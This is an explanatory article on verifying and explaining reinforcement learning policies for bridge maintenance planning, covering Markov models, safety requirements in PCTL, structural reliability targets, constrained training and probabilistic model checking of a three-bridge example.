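# Verifying and Explaining the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Policies for Infrastructure Maintenance

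## Maintenance planning as a decision that can be learned

Infrastructure maintenance planning means deciding each year which bridges, rails or pipes to inspect, repair or replace with the money available. Owners have mostly relied on written rules and engineering judgement. Since about 2018, researchers have also trained programs to do this by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries decisions in a simulator, receives a score, and gradually shifts towards decisions that score well. The result is a policy, usually a neural network, that maps the observed condition of the structures to a maintenance action.

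A neural network is a long list of numbers, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them which bridge the policy would neglect. Anyone who wants to use the policy has to show by other methods that it is safe. These methods analyze a mathematical model of the bridges, so their value depends on how far a proof about the model holds for a real structure. Gross (2026) carried out such an analysis in *COOL-MC* for a simulated network of three bridges. He describes it as the first to combine formal verification with explanation for maintenance policies.

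### How a bridge owner decides now

Maintenance planning starts with inspection. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) reviews every year whether the states inspect their bridges properly, using the criteria in its *National Bridge Inspection Program (NBIP) Metrics* (2026). Routine inspections are normally 24 months apart, with a tolerance of up to three months. Some bridges are inspected more often, and those that meet FHWA-approved criteria can go up to 72 months between inspections.

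Inspectors rate the condition of each main component of a bridge (the deck, the superstructure that carries it, and the substructure of piers and abutments). The National Bridge Inventory, the federal database of highway bridges, uses a scale from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). A rating of 7 or higher is good, 5 or 6 is fair, and 4 or lower on any main component makes the bridge poor. A federal specification in effect since 2022 puts more weight on finer data, with inspectors recording what proportion of each element, such as the girders or the bearings, is in each of four condition states.

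Planners usually use a threshold to turn condition ratings into repair decisions. In *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization*, Moayyedi and Yang (2026) describe a common "action trigger" that recommends rehabilitation once a component's rating is at or below 4. Owners who collect more detailed data often combine it into a single number before applying a threshold. California, for example, computes a health index for each bridge and flags it for major work when the index falls below 70. Bridge management software stores the inspection results, forecasts how conditions will change, and ranks the candidate jobs against the budget. According to the Technical University of Munich's project page *Intelligent Infrastructure Maintenance with Deep Reinforcement Learning (INFRA.RELEARN)*, planning for transport, energy and water networks still relies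 mainly on fixed rules and ad-hoc optimisation.

Thresholds are easy to audit, but they work poorly when money is short, as it usually is. Virginia's transport department has reported that half the state's bridges are past their intended service lives, and that replacing the ageing ones over the next 50 years would cost five times the funding it expects (cited in Saifullah, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with centralized training and decentralized execution*). If ten bridges reach rating 4 in a year when the budget covers three, the threshold doesn't determine which three to choose. It also doesn't show whether a cheap repair at rating 6 would have avoided the problem. Both questions are about how today's action changes the choices available later, and such questions have a standard mathematical form.

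### One bridge as a Markov decision process

A simple model of a bridge sorts its condition into three *states*, Good, Fair and Poor. Each year the owner picks an *action*, such as doing nothing or rehabilitating the bridge. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each state next year, given this year's state and action, and a *reward* scores the outcome on both condition and cost. A model with these parts is a Markov decision process (MDP) if the next state depends only on the present state and action. In such a model, a bridge that has been Fair for twenty years is no more likely to become Poor than one that became Fair last year, unless the modeller adds age to the state.

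In *Universal decision-making system for life cycle maintenance of bridge*, Chen, Chai and Li estimated such a model from US inventory records of 1,426 bridges. The model has six actions, and the table below shows two of them. Rehabilitation costs about 1.01 million dollars on average. The last column combines the model's reward for each change of condition with its penalty of half a point per million dollars spent.

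| Condition now | Action | Good next year | Fair next year | Poor next year | Expected reward this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | nothing | 99% | 1% | 0% | 2.96 |
| Good | rehabilitate | 95% | 5% | 0% | 2.30 |
| Fair | nothing | 0% | 98% | 2% | −0.04 |
| Fair | rehabilitate | 2% | 97% | 1% | −0.48 |
| Poor | nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1.00 |
| Poor | rehabilitate | 6% | 20% | 74% | −0.54 |

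A policy for this model is just a choice of action for each row label: nothing if Good, say, and rehabilitation if Fair or Poor. To compare policies one adds up the rewards over the years, shrinking each later year by a discount factor γ. Chen and his co-authors use 0.95, so a point next year is worth 0.95 of a point now. The best achievable total from state *s*, written *V(s)*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

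$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the best action now plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. With three states, a computer solves this instantly.

Over an unlimited horizon with only these two actions, a policy that rehabilitates Fair and Poor bridges is worth about 7.8 points from a Fair start, while one that waits until the bridge is Poor is worth about 1.9. Rehabilitating a Fair bridge scores worse than doing nothing this year, as the last column shows, but the small yearly chance of returning it to Good, where it earns nearly 3 points a year, more than makes up the difference.

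The solution also values a Poor bridge at about 12.9 points, more than a Fair one, which no owner would agree with. This happens because the reward table gives 5 points for a jump from Poor to Good, and because Poor bridges in the records returned to Good three times as often as Fair ones. The records themselves are also unreliable. In another of the study's tables, a Poor bridge marked for replacement has a 68% chance of still being Poor afterwards, which cannot be true of a new bridge. The inventory's work code probably covers proposed work as well as completed work. Checking the algebra would not expose either problem, because the algebra is correct.

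### When the condition itself is uncertain

An MDP assumes that the planner knows the true state. Inspectors see surfaces, and trained inspectors can differ by several points on the same component. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds this to the model: the true state stays hidden, and the planner receives an observation whose probability depends on it. The planner then works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over the true conditions given all inspections and actions so far. After action *a* and observation *o*, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

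$$b'(s')\;\propto\;p(o\mid s',a)\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)$$

The sum updates the old belief for a year of deterioration or repair, and the factor in front reweights the result by how likely the inspection report is under each condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecast gives a bridge a 10% chance of being Poor and a 90% chance of being Fair. The inspector reports Poor, which inspectors do for 80% of Poor bridges and 10% of Fair ones. The belief in Poor then rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. A POMDP policy might pay for a second, better inspection at this point, whereas a threshold rule would take the first report as correct.

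A POMDP takes more computation than an MDP because beliefs vary continuously and can't be listed in a finite table of states. Saifullah and colleagues note that the standard solvers become impractical for infrastructure with many components. A POMDP also needs data on how often inspectors are wrong. Gross says he used an MDP, which treats every rating as true, because such data are rare. His policy acts on a fresh rating every year, but a US bridge on the regular schedule is rated every two years, so part of the input would be out of date even if inspectors were perfect.

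### Learning a policy by trial in a simulator

Solving the Bellman equation exactly requires a pass over every state and every action. With ten condition ratings and four actions per bridge, *n* bridges have 10ⁿ joint states and 4ⁿ joint actions.

| Bridges | Condition states | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 billion | about 1 million |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | about 1.1 trillion |

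The remaining budget and the calendar year multiply the number of states further, to 156,579 in Gross's three-bridge model. A model of thousands of assets would be far too large for exact methods. Modeling each bridge separately would not work either, because the bridges share a budget and spending on one leaves less for the others.

Reinforcement learning avoids the full pass. The simulator holds the transition probabilities and plays out one possible history at a time. In Q-learning, one of the older methods, the program keeps an estimate *Q(s,a)* of the long-run value of each action in each state. After every simulated year, with reward *r* and next state *s′*, it moves the estimate a fraction α of the way towards what it has just found:

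$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]$$

Suppose all estimates start at zero, α is 0.1, and the simulated owner rehabilitates a Poor bridge, which then becomes Fair. The reward is 2 points for the improvement minus 0.5 for the cost, so the estimate for "rehabilitate when Poor" rises from 0 to 0.15. Over many thousands of such steps, the value of good states spreads back to the actions that lead to them. The program has to keep trying actions that look inferior, because an estimate that is too low can be corrected only by trying the action. Chen and his co-authors started with every action chosen at random and then lowered the random share to 10%.

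A table of *Q* values would still need an entry for each state and action. In deep Q-learning, a neural network replaces the table and computes the estimate from the state, so experience with one combination of conditions changes the estimates for similar ones. This allows the method to handle large networks of bridges. It also makes safety a separate question, because the neural network returns an action even for combinations that never came up in training, and training does not establish whether that action is sensible.

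Researchers applied Markov models to maintenance planning before they applied neural networks. Gross cites 1991 work by Gopal and Majidzadeh that applied Markov decision processes to maintenance. He also cites two 1995 papers, one by Hawk on the deterioration models in BRIDGIT, a bridge management program, and one by Ellis, Jiang and Corotis on inspection and repair under partial observability. In *Managing engineering systems with large state and action spaces*, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou (2018) trained a neural network policy for a steel truss bridge in a corrosive environment. The policy chooses one of four maintenance actions for each component and decides whether to inspect the bridge.

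*Reinforcement Learning in the Maintenance of Civil Infrastructures* (Wei, Jin and Li, 2019) applied deep Q-learning to a cable-stayed bridge. Wei's journal article *Optimal policy for structure maintenance* appeared the same year. According to Chen and colleagues, Wei's work covered a simple bridge deck with 7 components and a long-span cable-stayed bridge with 263. With four actions for each of 263 components, the number of joint actions would have 159 digits. Gross later took his deterioration rates for ratings 4 to 7 from Wei's values for stay cables, so his model applies rates meant for one kind of component to whole bridges.

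Plain deep Q-learning still has to compare all joint actions. Later work splits up the decision. Saifullah and colleagues give each asset its own small network, which takes only that asset's condition as input and picks one of four repair options, from doing nothing to reconstruction, and one of three levels of inspection. During training, a second network scores the combined result for the whole system, so that the separate policies learn to share a budget. In a simulation of the roads and bridges of Hampton Roads, Virginia, this method consistently beat the standard management rules they compared it with. Multi-year budgets remain difficult. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (Fard and Yuan, 2025) still lists the combinatorial number of actions among the main obstacles.

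Good scores in a simulator are limited evidence that a maintenance policy is sound. After training, Chen and his co-authors tested their policy on 100 simulated 30-year histories, and it beat the expected reward in 98 of them. But they also published the values their network had learned, and some of these are hard to reconcile with their transition tables. For a Good bridge, the network gives the highest value to widening with deck work, which costs about $770,000 on average. According to the tables, a bridge treated this way has a 13% chance of dropping to Fair within the year, compared with 1% if it is left alone. For a Poor bridge, the network favours a category of structural work that costs three times as much as rehabilitation and improves the bridge less often.

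The study cautions that its reward settings were not validated by experts and may have distorted the values. That does not explain the widening, because doing nothing to a Good bridge scores higher under the same rewards. Incomplete training or an error in the printed table seems more likely. An anomaly like this is easy to spot by eye with three states, but finding one among ten billion requires a tool.

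### Verifying, explaining and certifying

Papers and vendors alike tend to run three different claims together under the word "safe" or "trustworthy".

*Verifying* a policy means showing that a stated property holds in a model, for example that the probability of any bridge failing within 20 years is below 5%. Verification covers every history the model allows, including rare ones that a hundred simulated runs would miss. It would detect the widened bridge above if the property forbade major work on bridges in good condition, but it would not detect the valuation that ranks a Poor bridge above a Fair one, because that follows correctly from the model's numbers. Gross describes his results as exact guarantees but makes clear that they apply to the modelled MDP, whose transition probabilities are artificial.

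*Explaining* a policy means showing why it chooses an action, for example by identifying which inputs affected the decision or what it would have done if bridge 2 had been in better condition. Moayyedi and Yang distinguish explainability, which is insight gained after the fact, from interpretability, where the rule is simple enough for a person to follow directly, as with a small decision tree. Neither implies that a policy is safe. Chen's policy can be printed as a table of 18 values, and a reader can see exactly why it widens good bridges, but this doesn't make the policy any better. A policy can also pass every check on a model without anyone being able to say why it acts as it does.

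*Certifying* a system means that an accountable body accepts it for a stated use. FHWA's yearly review of state inspection programmes works in a similar way, though it covers inspection and not planning algorithms. A reviewer with authority to apply the published requirements rates each one on a four-level scale, and a state that fails one has 45 days to correct the deficiency or submit a plan for doing so. A proof or an explanation can be evidence in such a process, but it cannot replace the decision, because somebody still has to judge whether the model resembles the bridges and whether the property was the right one to ask for.

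### A planner that acts once a year

Much of the research on safe reinforcement learning concerns machines such as robots and vehicles, which act too many times a second for a person to approve each action. Human review is practical for a maintenance policy because it issues only one set of recommendations a year. An engineer has weeks to read them, send someone to inspect a doubtful bridge, and overrule the policy.

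However, the slow pace also makes mistakes harder to detect. Designers can see immediately when a vehicle brakes too late, but a repair wrongly skipped this year may not affect the ratings for a long time. If the condition drops just after an inspection, the next routine visit may be two years away.

Chance makes an error in the model even slower to detect. Suppose the model assumes that 2% of Fair bridges become Poor each year, as in the table above, and the true figure is 4%. An owner with 100 Fair bridges would expect two drops in the first year and see four on average. But four or more would occur about one year in seven even if the model were right, so the first year's count is only weak evidence of an error. Over five years, the owner would see about twenty drops instead of the predicted ten, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. By then, the policy would have based five years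 of decisions on half the true deterioration rate.

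## Setting the safety requirement

Before anyone can check a maintenance policy, its owner has to say what it must prevent. "Keep the bridges safe" is too vague, because a computer can only check a statement that is either true or false of the model. The owner can write such a statement by starting from a hazard, such as corrosion weakening a girder between inspections, and specifying the event to avoid, the time period, whether the event concerns one bridge or any bridge in the network, and the highest acceptable probability of the event.

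In Gross's example for his three bridges, the event is a bridge reaching rating 0, the period is 20 years, the population is the whole network and the probability is 5%. The event has to be something the model can represent. His model has a condition rating for each bridge but no river levels or truck weights, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of a collapse in a flood. The calculated probability also depends on the bridges' starting condition. Gross draws each starting rating at random from 7, 8 and 9 to represent a network recently put into service. An owner whose bridges mostly rate 5 could not rely on his result, even if the deterioration rates were right.

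### Writing it as a formula

Gross writes his requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hansson and Jonsson published in 1994. The modeller first labels the states. For example, the label "failed" marks every state in which at least one bridge has rating 0, "any_critical" marks those with a bridge at 2 or lower, "any_serious" marks those with a bridge at 3 or lower, and "all_good" marks those with every bridge at 7 or higher. A formula then describes a course of events and sets a limit on its probability.

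| Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| P≤0.05(◇ failed) | The probability that a bridge ever fails is at most 5%. (True or false) |
| P=?(◇ failed) | What is the probability that a bridge ever fails? (A number) |
| P≤0.05(◇≤20 failed) | The probability that a bridge fails within 20 steps is at most 5%. |
| P≥0.95(¬any_critical U all_good) | With a probability of at least 95%, the whole network gets to good condition, and no bridge becomes critical before it does. |

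The diamond means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Gross uses the diamond without a time bound, but every run of his model stops at year 20, so "eventually" means "within 20 years". If someone extended the model to 50 years, the same formula would become a much stricter requirement. Writing a time bound into the formula avoids this, but the bound counts model steps, not years. The first step in Gross's model draws the starting ratings, so covering 20 years probably requires a bound of 21.

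The "until" formula has a less obvious flaw. Gross's bridges all start at 7 or better, which means that "all_good" is true as soon as the run begins. The formula therefore holds with probability 1 however badly the policy behaves afterwards. What the owner wants to know is what happens once a bridge has deteriorated, and that takes a formula inside a formula:

P≤0(◇ (any_serious ∧ ¬any_critical ∧ ¬P≥0.95(¬any_critical U all_good)))

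The formula is true if the policy never reaches a state where a bridge is serious, none is critical yet, and the chance of restoring the whole network in time is below 95%. Even this version is unreliable at the end of the run, because a bridge that turns serious in the last year has no time left to recover. The formula would then be false for a reason that has little to do with the policy.

### Several meanings of "safe"

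An owner who asks for safe bridges could mean any of the following.

| What the owner might mean | Formula |
|---|---|
| A failure anywhere in the network is unlikely. | P≤0.05(◇≤20 failed) |
| No single bridge carries most of the risk. | P≤0.02(◇≤20 bridge 1 at 0), and likewise for bridges 2 and 3 |
| Bridges stay well away from failure. | P≤0.05(◇≤20 any_critical) |
| No bridge is ever one bad year from failure. | P≤0(◇≤20 (¬failed ∧ P>0.001(◇≤1 failed))) |
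| There is always money for an urgent repair. | P≤0.01(◇≤20 (any_serious ∧ budget_empty)) |

Whether a policy passes can depend on which safety requirement is chosen. Gross's trained policy would pass the formula in the top row, with a computed failure probability of 3.55%, but it would fail the one about critical condition, where the probability is 11.9%. The probability that some bridge reaches poor condition is 36.2%.

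The limit on the whole network also doesn't restrict how the risk is divided among the bridges. A policy could meet it by maintaining two bridges well and leaving nearly all of the 5% on the third, which people living beside that bridge might not consider safe. The "one bad year" formula is strict in a different way, because it applies to every state the policy can reach and not to an average over all histories. In Gross's model, an untreated bridge drops by at most one rating a year, so only a bridge at rating 1 can fail within the next year. The formula therefore nearly forbids the policy from leaving any bridge at rating 1 unrepaired.

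### Targets in structural codes

Gross doesn't derive his 5% from anything, and an owner would need a reason for the number. Structural engineers have for decades published acceptable failure probabilities as values of a reliability index β. The failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the margin between a structure's strength and its load is normally distributed, β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero. Köhler (2025) stresses in *Structural Safety Criteria* that an index is meaningless without the period it refers to.

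Two widely used sets of targets come from EN 1990, the Eurocode that sets the basis for structural design in Europe, and from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international expert group. The EN 1990 values below are from the 2002 edition. JCSS's *Target Reliability* sets different targets depending on the relative cost of making a structure safer. The consequence classes of the two sources match only roughly.

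| Consequences of failure | EN 1990, 50 years | EN 1990, 1 year | JCSS, 1 year, normal cost of safety | JCSS, 1 year, large cost of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.3 (4.8×10⁻⁴) | 4.2 (1.3×10⁻⁵) | 3.7 (1.1×10⁻⁴) | 3.1 (9.7×10⁻⁴) |
| Medium | 3.8 (7.2×10⁻⁵) | 4.7 (1.3×10⁻⁶) | 4.2 (1.3×10⁻⁵) | 3.3 (4.8×10⁻⁴) |
| High | 4.3 (8.5×10⁻⁶) | 5.2 (1.0×10⁻⁷) | 4.4 (5.4×10⁻⁶) | 3.7 (1.1×10⁻⁴) |

The two EN 1990 columns express nearly the same requirement. If a structure has a failure probability of 1.3×10⁻⁶ each year and the years are independent, its failure probability over 50 years is about 50 times as large, or 6.5×10⁻⁵, which corresponds to β ≈ 3.8. Multiplying by 50 overstates the risk if a bridge may have a hidden flaw that weakens it every year, because a bridge that survives one year is less likely to have the flaw and so more likely to survive the next.

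Engineers usually cite the 2015 edition of ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, for the same one-year values as JCSS. These differ from the Eurocode's by a factor of ten for a structure with medium consequences, so neither set can be a measurement of what society accepts. JCSS derived its targets from cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures and calls them tentative. Past practice has a good deal of influence on the Eurocodes. Formichi (2025), in *EN 1990 ‘Eurocode: Basis of structural and geotechnical design’*, quotes the European Commission's background report, according to which a full optimisation would have required changes such as a safety factor on snow loads of 2.35 instead of 1.5. The report advised caution about such a jump, partly because the track record of existing designs showed no urgent need for it. Formichi, who chairs the committee responsible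 for EN 1990, says that 3.8 is still the central value in the second generation of the code and that national authorities decide on the target. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, say that target levels are still under discussion.

Maintenance policies apply to existing structures, for which JCSS says the reliability target should usually be lower because strengthening a finished bridge costs much more than strengthening its design before construction. For a main bridge, which JCSS classes as a high-consequence structure, moving from the "normal cost" column to the "large cost" column would raise the acceptable yearly probability of failure about twentyfold, from 5.4×10⁻⁶ to 1.1×10⁻⁴. The Dutch standard NEN 8700 also allows a lower reliability index for existing buildings than for new ones.

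The Eurocode has a separate part, EN 1990-2, for assessing existing structures. iTeh Standards' *Eurocode* (2026) lists 27 November 2025 as the end of the formal vote and 17 March 2026 as the publication date. EN 1990-2 does not automatically give existing structures a lower target. Lang (2025), in *EN 1990-2 ‘Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design’*, keeps β at 3.8 when assessing a concrete floor beam in a 1940s industrial building that is to become a cultural centre. With the steel strength assumed from old records, the beam can carry a bending moment of 152 kNm but needs to carry 223 kNm, so it fails. Engineers then test steel from a single reinforcing bar and find it stronger than assumed. This raises the calculated capacity to 233 kNm, so the beam passes without being altered.

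A code target is therefore a number to compare with the result of a prescribed calculation, not a forecast of how many structures will collapse. Neither the Eurocode nor the JCSS targets account for gross human error, and the JCSS values apply to structures as designed, not as built. Köhler warns that the reliability computed for a real, deteriorating structure is hard to compare with an absolute requirement. Comparing a code target with a maintenance model is harder still, because an inspector's rating of 0 and a load exceeding a beam's strength are different events.

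### From a network to one bridge and one year

Even a rough comparison needs both numbers in the same units. If *P* is the probability of at least one failure among *n* bridges in *T* years, and every bridge has the same independent chance *p* of failing each year, then

$$p=1-(1-P)^{1/(nT)}$$

Gross's limit of 5% for three bridges over 20 years covers 60 bridge-years, which gives *p* ≈ 8.5×10⁻⁴ per bridge and year, or a one-year β of about 3.1. For probabilities this small, dividing 5% by 60 gives almost the same answer. The conversion also works in the other direction:

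| One-year target for each bridge | Failure probability per bridge and year | Limit for three bridges over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gross's example, β ≈ 3.1 | 8.5×10⁻⁴ | 5% |
| JCSS, high consequences, large cost of safety, β = 3.7 | 1.1×10⁻⁴ | 0.65% |
| JCSS, high consequences, normal cost of safety, β = 4.4 | 5.4×10⁻⁶ | 0.03% |
| EN 1990, medium consequences, β = 4.7 | 1.3×10⁻⁶ | 0.008% |

If rating 0 meant structural failure, the 5% limit would be about eight times looser than the most lenient JCSS value for a main bridge, and more than 600 times looser than the Eurocode's. An owner could still defend 5% by arguing that a bridge near rating 0 would be closed to traffic, but safety would then depend on the closure, which the model does not include.

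The formula spreads the risk evenly over the years, but in Gross's model the risk is uneven. A bridge that starts at a rating of 7 and loses at most one rating a year cannot fail before year 7. If the network's whole 5% risk falls in the remaining 14 years, the average annual risk in those years is about 1.2×10⁻³ per bridge, and it may be higher near the end. An owner who cares about the risk in each year should set a limit for each year.

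The size of the network matters as well. If each bridge has a yearly failure rate that gives three bridges a 5% chance of at least one failure, the same rate would give 100 bridges an 82% chance. Keeping the limit at 5% for 100 bridges would require each bridge to be over 30 times safer. A limit per bridge stays the same as the network grows, but the expected number of failures then increases with the number of bridges.

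### Why a reward is not a requirement

Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, and a reward that punishes failure is not the same as a safety requirement. In Gross's model, the policy earns 1 − *c*/12 for every year that doesn't end the run, where *c* is the cost of that year's work, between 0 and 10 budget units. (He gives the range of the reward as 0.5 to 1, but his formula goes down to 0.17.) A failure ends the run, so its only penalty is the loss of the remaining years' rewards.

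Suppose that, in this model, policy A spends 2 units a year and never loses a bridge, while policy B spends 1 unit a year and has a 20% chance of losing a bridge in year 15. Without discounting, A scores 15.8 points over the 20 years and B scores 16.5 on average. Training would favour B, even though its failure probability is four times the 5% limit.

Subtracting an extra penalty of more than 3.3 points for a failure would put A ahead. But the designer could calculate that figure only because both failure probabilities were known, and it would be different for other policies. A penalty sets the trade-off between money and failures, and the failure probability follows from that trade-off. The trade-off can also shift during a run. Gross found that his policy had learned to reduce maintenance towards the end of the 20 years, when a failure would forfeit few points.

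### Training under constraints

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit α on some quantity, such as money spent or expected damage, separately from the reward. The program then looks for the cheapest policy that stays within that limit. *Deep reinforcement learning driven inspection and maintenance planning under incomplete information and constraints* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2020) applies this approach to budgets and to risk, and handles the two differently.

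Their budget limit is hard, meaning it holds in every simulated history. They add the money already spent in the current budget cycle to the state, so the policy can take it into account. If the policy picks work that would exceed the limit, the simulator cancels all repairs and inspections for that year.

Their risk limit is soft and holds only on average. They define risk as the expected damage cost over the life of the system, with later costs discounted, and they enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as a price on risk:

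$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t+\lambda\Big(\sum_t\gamma^t g_t-\alpha\Big)\Big]$$

Here *c* is the total cost in a year, *g* is the damage cost, γ is the discount factor and π is the policy. The program searches for the penalty λ, which a designer would otherwise have to guess. It starts with some value of λ and trains the policy to minimise the combined cost. After each simulated history it compares the risk with the limit. If the limit is 2 and the risk is 2.6, λ goes up by a small fraction of the 0.6 difference, which gives damage more weight in the next round. If the risk is below the limit, λ goes down. Damage is already part of the total cost, so a λ of 0.4 means that each unit of damage counts as 1.4.

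A policy can meet a limit on average loss and still sometimes lead to complete failure. In the paper's experiments, a complete failure causes an immediate loss of 50 times the cost of rebuilding the system. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller running losses, a policy with no damage in 24 histories out of 25 and a complete failure in the other would exactly meet a limit of 2 rebuild costs. Discounting loosens the limit further, because a failure in the last of the 50 years counts for 29% as much as one at the start.

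The same method can limit the failure probability directly, by setting *g* to 1 whenever the system enters the failed state and removing the discount. If the owner rebuilds and the system fails again, the sum counts both failures, which makes the limit conservative. Andriotis and Papakonstantinou describe this version, but in their experiments they express every limit as a multiple of the rebuild cost.

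They tested the method on a simulated system of ten deteriorating components over 50 years. The components form links between two points, as in a small road network, and the system fails when no route between the points is left. An inspection identifies a component's damage state correctly 70% to 84% of the time. When there were no constraints, the best conventional rule they tried cost about 42% more than the learned policy.

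They then capped spending at between 5% and 30% of the rebuild cost per five-year cycle. Caps above 25% made practically no difference. Under tighter caps, the policies cut inspections to save money for major repairs. Lowering the cap from 20% to 15% raised the risk considerably while saving little on maintenance over the 50 years. The average failure probability peaked just before each new budget cycle. In one simulated history, a component failed in year 38 and stayed out of service until new funding arrived in year 40.

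Andriotis and Papakonstantinou tested risk limits from 1 to 3.25 times the cost of rebuilding. Limits above 2.75 had practically no effect. Stricter limits led to more frequent maintenance, but spending on inspection hardly changed, since components that are often repaired spend less time in doubtful condition. With limits below 2, the policies replaced components so often that the researchers consider them unrealistic. A risk limit can therefore be achievable in the model but useless to an owner, and it is better to find this out before writing the limit into a contract.

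More recent work, such as Fard and Yuan's framework and Gross's model, has concentrated on budgets. Gross sets a hard cap of 10 units per four-year cycle, and unspent money does not carry over. If the policy picks work that exceeds the remaining budget, the simulator switches to the first affordable action on its list, which is to do nothing on all three bridges. Gross trained the policy on the reward alone, with no limit on failure, so he could only find out whether it meets the 5% limit by computing the probability of failure afterwards.

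## Checking a trained policy on its model

A trained policy is a fixed rule. If an owner follows it in the model, the outcome depends only on chance, so a computer can calculate the probability of a failure without running simulations. Computer scientists call this calculation probabilistic model checking. Gross used it to obtain the 3.55% for his three bridges. The method is easiest to follow on a model small enough to work through by hand.

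### One bridge over three years

Suppose a bridge is Good, Poor or Failed. The policy leaves a Good bridge alone and repairs a Poor one, and a Failed bridge stays Failed. The yearly probabilities, which are invented, look like this:

| Condition now | Action | Good next year | Poor next year | Failed next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | nothing | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Poor | repair | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
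| Failed | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The owner wants to know how likely a Good bridge is to fail within three years. The calculation starts at the end of the period and works backwards. With one year left, a Good bridge cannot fail, because it would have to become Poor first. A Poor bridge fails with probability 0.05.

With two years left, a Good bridge has a 0.9 chance of being Good next year, when its remaining risk is zero, and a 0.1 chance of being Poor, when its remaining risk is 0.05. Its total risk is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. A Poor bridge can fail at once, or stay Poor and fail the year after, so its risk is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0575. One more step back gives the answer:

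0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.0575 = 0.01025, or 1.025%

In general, if *xₖ(s)* is the probability of failure within *k* years from condition *s*, and *P(s,s′)* is the yearly probability of moving from *s* to *s′*, then

$$x_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,x_{k-1}(s')$$

where *x* is always 1 for a Failed bridge and *x₀* is 0 for the other conditions.

Adding up the individual histories gives the same result. The bridge can go from Good to Poor to Failed (probability 0.005), spend an extra year in Good first (0.0045), or spend an extra year in Poor (0.00075). The number of possible histories multiplies with every year, while the backward method needs only one number for each condition and year.

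The same calculation covers the other starting conditions. A bridge that is already Poor has a 6.3% chance of failing within three years. Over 20 years, the risk for a Good bridge rises to 9.6%, and with no time limit it is 100%, because failure always remains possible and is permanent. A checker can also compute the average time until an event, as Gross describes in a study of ordering policies for blood platelets. For this bridge, the average time from Good to Failed is 190 years, which sounds much safer than a 9.6% chance of failure within 20 years, although both figures describe the same bridge under the same policy.

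Simulation can only estimate these probabilities. A thousand simulated three-year histories of the Good bridge would contain about 10 failures on average, but a single batch could easily contain from 5 to 16.

### The model under a fixed policy

The table above is for one policy. The full MDP would also include a row for leaving a Poor bridge unrepaired, which might stay Poor with probability 0.8 and fail with probability 0.2. A policy that always repairs never uses that row, so the checker can omit it, along with any state the bridge could reach only through neglect. The result is the *induced Markov chain*, which has one row of probabilities per state and no choices.

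A checker can also find the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve in the model by keeping all the rows and taking the safest action at each backward step. In the example, this minimum is also 1.025%, because repairing a Poor bridge is always safer than leaving it. When the trained policy's failure probability is higher than the minimum, the difference is the risk that a safer policy could avoid.

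### The three-bridge model and its network

Gross wrote his model in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems. A state consists of seven values: the three condition ratings, the remaining budget, the year within the four-year budget cycle, the year overall, and a flag for the opening step in which the model draws the starting ratings. Each year the policy chooses one action per bridge, at these costs:

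| Action | Cost in budget units |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Minor maintenance | 1 |
| Major maintenance | 2 |
| Replacement | 4 |

The budget of 10 units per cycle would pay for two replacements and one major repair. Spread evenly, it comes to 2.5 units a year, less than the cost of one minor repair on every bridge. The lower the rating of an untreated bridge, the more likely it is to drop another point within the year.

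Gross trained the network with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. The network outputs a probability for each action. After each batch of simulated experience, PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, lowers that of the others, and limits how much one update can change the policy. The network has four layers of 512 neurons and about 800,000 adjustable numbers. Training used 10,000 simulated runs of up to 20 years each, or at most 200,000 simulated years. The full model contains 50.9 million possible transitions, so training can have covered only a small fraction of them.

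### Building the chain state by state

Gross used COOL-MC for this analysis, a tool he and three colleagues introduced in 2022. It connects reinforcement learning software to Storm, an open-source model checker in development since 2012.

COOL-MC starts in the model's initial state and feeds it to the network, which outputs an action. Suppose COOL-MC has reached a state in year 0 with ratings 7, 8 and 9 and the full budget, and the network outputs minor maintenance on bridges 1 and 2 and major maintenance on bridge 3. This costs 4 units and leaves 6. COOL-MC then looks up which ratings each bridge could have next year. If each bridge has two possible ratings, there are eight possible next states, and the probability of each is the product of the three bridges' probabilities. COOL-MC adds these states and probabilities to the chain, then repeats the process from a state it has not visited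 until none are left.

COOL-MC uses only the network's output in each state and doesn't analyze its 800,000 parameters, so the network's size and design don't matter. Gross and his colleagues point out that other methods translate the network itself into mathematical constraints, which limits the kinds of network they can handle.

If the question is whether a bridge ever reaches poor condition, the construction can stop exploring a path as soon as one does. This is probably why the chain has only 5,174 states for that question but 27,856 for the question about failure.

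When the chain is complete, Storm runs the backward calculation. Every step in the bridge model advances the year, so the chain never returns to an earlier state and one backward pass is enough. The result is exact for the model, apart from rounding.

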